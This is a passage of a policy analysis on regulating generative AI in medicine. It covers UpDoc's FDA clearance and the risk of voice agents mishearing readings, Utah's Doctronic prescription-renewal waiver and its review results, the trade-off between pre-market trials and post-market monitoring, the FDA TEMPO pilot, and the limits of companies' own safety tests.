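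In September, the government said the FDA had authorised no generative AI device. This could mean either that the FDA does not count a device as generative AI when its language model only handles the conversation, or that the cleared version differs from the one the company describes.

Innolitics traces UpDoc to a randomised trial at Stanford University, published in *JAMA Network Open* in December 2023, of a voice-based AI tool for managing insulin prescriptions. This is better evidence than most health apps have, but it does not supply the evidence missing from the FDA's file. The trial ended in December 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4, one of the models UpDoc was reportedly using by 2024. It also covered only basal insulin, while the cleared product also handles mealtime and premixed insulins.

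### What happens if the agent mishears a number

Innolitics argues that with the dose calculation fixed, the main danger is that the language model will extract the wrong facts from the conversation. This makes a communication task the riskiest part of the treatment tool.

Averaging and dose limits protect well against occasional mistakes but poorly against consistent ones. Suppose the plan has a target range of 80 to 130 milligrams per decilitre and averages three readings before changing the dose. A patient says "one fifteen" and the agent records 150. If the other two readings are correctly recorded as 115, the average is about 127 and the dose stays the same. But if the agent mishears the patient's accent this way all three times, the average is 150 and the dose may rise by 20%, even though the patient's blood sugar was in range.

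Neither protects a patient if the agent mistakes a spoken "sixty" for "one sixty". A reading of 60 is dangerously low, and the app should tell the patient to eat something sweet, but it will not do so for 160.

The symptom lock has the same weakness. The company says UpDoc does not interpret symptoms and only records whether they are present. But a patient might say "I went a bit wobbly after lunch" instead of naming a symptom from a list. Deciding whether that counts as a symptom requires interpretation, and if the agent treats it as small talk, the system does not lock.

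Neither public FDA document reports how often the agent records spoken values or symptoms correctly. The company may have given the FDA these figures privately, but without them, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone tested the conversation as thoroughly as the calculation.

A clinical trial would be a poor way to measure how often a voice agent records patients' spoken readings incorrectly. Testers could play the agent thousands of recorded readings in different accents, with background noise and with patients who correct themselves, and count the errors. The agent could also read each number back for confirmation. After launch, the company could keep measuring the error rate by comparing what patients with connected meters say with what their meters recorded.

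### Changes the company may make without asking again

With the clearance, the FDA approved a predetermined change control plan, which lists changes that the company can make without a new submission. Each change must keep the dosing deterministic and the core clinical decisions unchanged. The software must pass every automated test, and data from a new source must match manually entered values exactly.

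Within those limits, the plan allows a wide range of changes. The company may add insulins, raise the maximum dose a clinician can set, redefine the symptoms the system recognises, and add input methods such as voice commands. It may also add languages such as Spanish and Mandarin, which the plan groups with changes to icons and screen layout.

Translation is a minor change for an app with buttons, but a voice agent also has to understand speech in the new language. Mandarin speakers often say 150 as "one hundred five", while 105 has an extra word for the zero. An agent that confuses the two would mistake a high reading for a normal one, or the reverse. The plan requires human factors evaluations in proportion to risk, which could catch this error if the company treats a new language as more than a cosmetic change.

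None of the plan's categories mentions replacing the language model. If a supplier retires the model, the company would have to decide whether the change is large enough to need a new submission.

### Utah's trial of automatic prescription renewals

UpDoc's maker limited what the AI decides and then went through federal review. In Utah, the company Doctronic lets its AI make a clinical decision, and doctors check the results in stages. Since January 2026, residents have been able to ask its chatbot to renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days.

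Doctronic could launch because Utah agreed not to enforce some of its laws. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state's licensing division will take no action over the AI's prescription renewals for 12 months, or against doctors merely because their names appear on them. The agreement does not affect federal law or patients' right to sue.

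Doctronic's executives consider the service part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). They would not tell ABC News whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. UpDoc, which applies a clinician's rule, needed clearance, while Doctronic, whose AI judges whether a treatment should continue, has so far operated under a state waiver. Calling the software a practitioner instead of a device has had much the same effect as calling version C an explainer.

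The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle, and the system checks a national pharmacy database for a newer prescription. The chatbot then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and overdue laboratory tests. It is not allowed to start a medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled drug, and it passes difficult cases to a doctor.

The agreement sets out three stages of review:

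| Stage | Patients | Review by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a looser version of stage two, in which the company would check only 10% of cases. The programme was still in stage one seven months after launch.

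The list of about 190 drugs includes lisinopril, several other ACE inhibitors and two blood thinners. A patient on lisinopril with an unread potassium result of 6.1 could therefore ask for another 90 days of tablets. The pharmacy database would show the prescription but not the blood test, so the decision could depend on what the patient tells the chatbot. If version A had described the result as nothing to worry about, the patient might honestly report that the tests were fine, and the communication error would then lead to a treatment error.

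### What the Utah results measure

In May, the state published results from the first five months. The results below cover all requests and are calculated from figures in Fierce Healthcare's report.

| AI's decision | Reviewing doctor's opinion | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 66% |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 6% |
| Pass to a doctor | Agreed | 19% |
| Pass to a doctor | Too cautious | 9% |

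The first doctor agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended. After a second doctor reviewed the disputed ones, the share that at least one doctor considered appropriate rose to 97%. The second figure favors the AI because reviewing only disputed cases could only raise its score. A fairer check would also have given the second doctor a sample of the renewals that the first had approved.

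The doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the chatbot did not collect the potassium result, the doctor would not know about it either, and their decisions would match. The earlier evidence on automation bias is another reason for caution. Utah has since started an independent evaluation.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months in, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic itself rated the risk in disputed cases as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers who tried to abuse the system found potential weaknesses, though the state thought typical users were unlikely to come to harm. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

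The absence of incidents is encouraging, but the sample is small. If 250 patients have no serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1.2%. Doctors also approved every renewal in that stage, so the safety record reflects the AI and the doctors' review together.

Utah has since set clearer thresholds. In October 2026 it let another company, Nolla Health, use AI to issue first prescriptions for acne. Two doctors must approve each of the first 100, and the company can move to the next stage only with 95% agreement from doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). Doctronic's agreement with Utah lists what the company must measure but sets no such thresholds. Doctronic's result was 91% by one method of counting and 97% by another, so whether it met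 Nolla's 95% threshold would depend on the method. A regulator therefore has to specify how agreement is counted as well as the threshold.

### Objections from doctors and the state's reply

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and called for the programme's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the programme was a controlled test and pointed out that a doctor still reviewed every refill. This answers the worry about immediate harm but does not address the later stages, in which the AI will act first.

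Critics also dispute that renewals are routine. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, argues that a renewal often requires judging whether the patient's condition has changed, laboratory work is overdue or a new medicine interacts with the old one. The American College of Physicians (2026) asked the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

Doctronic replies that clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, and that people who run out of medicine also come to harm. If the usual alternative is a busy doctor's quick approval, an AI review with eight sets of questions may well be safer. Nobody has tested this, because the programme has no comparison group of ordinary renewals.

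In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello examined the contract. She found it unclear how accountable Doctronic would be for injuries and warned that vendors may change a tool after adoption with less scrutiny than at the start, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The state has since required changes to clarify liability and removed one drug from the list, according to slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*. It was also considering about 40 new pilot proposals.

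### Trading evidence before sale for monitoring afterwards

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asked whether stronger monitoring after sale could justify accepting more uncertainty beforehand. Supporters point out that monitoring, unlike a trial, covers every version of a product and every kind of patient, and that patients get the product sooner.

The main objection is that monitoring finds a harm only after it has happened to someone. How many people that means depends on how quickly the maker notices:

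**people harmed before anyone notices = patients a month × rate of extra harm × months until detection**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 patients use version D each month and that it seriously harms one in 1,000 of them, or ten a month. If the maker hears of only one case in ten and needs five reports to recognise a pattern, 50 people will have been harmed by then. If the maker instead checks every patient's potassium each month, it might notice the problem after ten people have been harmed.

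A trial before sale would probably have missed this fault, since a trial of 500 patients would have at most a 50% chance of including even one such case. A more common fault, one that harms 5% of patients, would produce about 25 cases in the same trial and 500 in the first month of an unrestricted launch. Monitoring can therefore replace some of the search for rare harms, but the maker should rule out common ones before sale. A staged release like Utah's is a sensible compromise because it limits how many people a common fault can affect.

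Whether later monitoring can replace trials also depends on whether the maker can detect harm. Version D's maker could do so if patients have regular blood tests. Doctronic must report bad outcomes when it "becomes aware" of them, but a patient who bleeds on a renewed blood thinner will go to a hospital, which may never tell Doctronic. Version A's errors would be even harder to find because a patient who wrongly believes a result is normal has no reason to complain. Lighter evidence before sale is often easiest to defend for communication tools, but monitoring is least likely to catch their worst mistakes.

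### The FDA's TEMPO pilot

The FDA is already trying a limited form of this substitution. In December 2025 it announced TEMPO, a pilot that lets selected companies supply digital health devices before the FDA has authorised them. The devices serve patients in ACCESS, a payment programme for chronic conditions run by the US Medicare and Medicaid agency. Jones Day's *FDA Drives Digital Health Forward With Pilot Program for Chronic Condition Devices* describes the pilot as a risk-based approach to enforcement.

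According to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*, AI-enabled tools can qualify for the FDA's pilot, though it is not specifically for generative AI. The FDA planned to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas, including behavioural health. The first manufacturer it chose was Dexcom, which makes glucose monitors.

The FDA pilot's conditions are stricter than Utah's in some ways. The FDA accepts only devices for clinician-supervised outpatient care and excludes those with potential for serious risk. Patients must consent to using a device in the pilot and to the FDA receiving their data. The pilot postpones the evidence requirement rather than waiving it because, according to Hogan Lovells, the FDA expects companies to use the results to support a later submission for full authorisation.

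Because the pilot excludes serious risk, regulators can learn only a limited amount from it about treatment tools. Version D would almost certainly not qualify, and UpDoc might not either, because its maker had to document the software as a "major level of concern". Version A would be a better candidate if it were limited to cholesterol results, counted as a device and formed part of supervised care.

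The FDA has so far been reluctant to go further. It gave UpDoc's maker some freedom to make later changes, but only after a review and only around a fixed calculation. A company outside the pilot must still meet the ordinary requirements before it sells a device. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency aims to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year.

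### How far to trust a company's own tests

Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. In its proposal to Utah, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. The study reported no clinical hallucinations. Both of Doctronic's founders were among the study's authors.

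These results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence about renewals. The patients had come with new complaints, whereas someone who wants more lisinopril may feel well while their potassium rises. Although no hallucinations were found in 500 cases, the true rate could still be up to about 0.6%, which would mean thousands of cases in a service with a million users.

Some companies publish safety tests that the law may not require. Hippocratic AI, whose products talk to patients, claims only non-diagnostic uses for them but has published large safety tests. Its example shows that a communication tool can still have substantial evidence behind it. A large test can reveal rare errors that a small trial would miss, and publishing it lets critics examine it.

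A large test can still be biased. A million easy conversations would not show how an agent handles a patient who mentions palpitations in passing. Readers need to know who chose the cases, who graded the answers, whether the company set the pass mark before the test, and whether it still sells the version it tested.

UpDoc's maker ran its own tests too, as device makers normally do, but the FDA could read the full file, ask for more and refuse clearance. A company that sells a communication tool outside device law gets no such review unless a customer insists on one. Hospitals could require access to the complete test results, including the failed conversations, as a condition of purchase.
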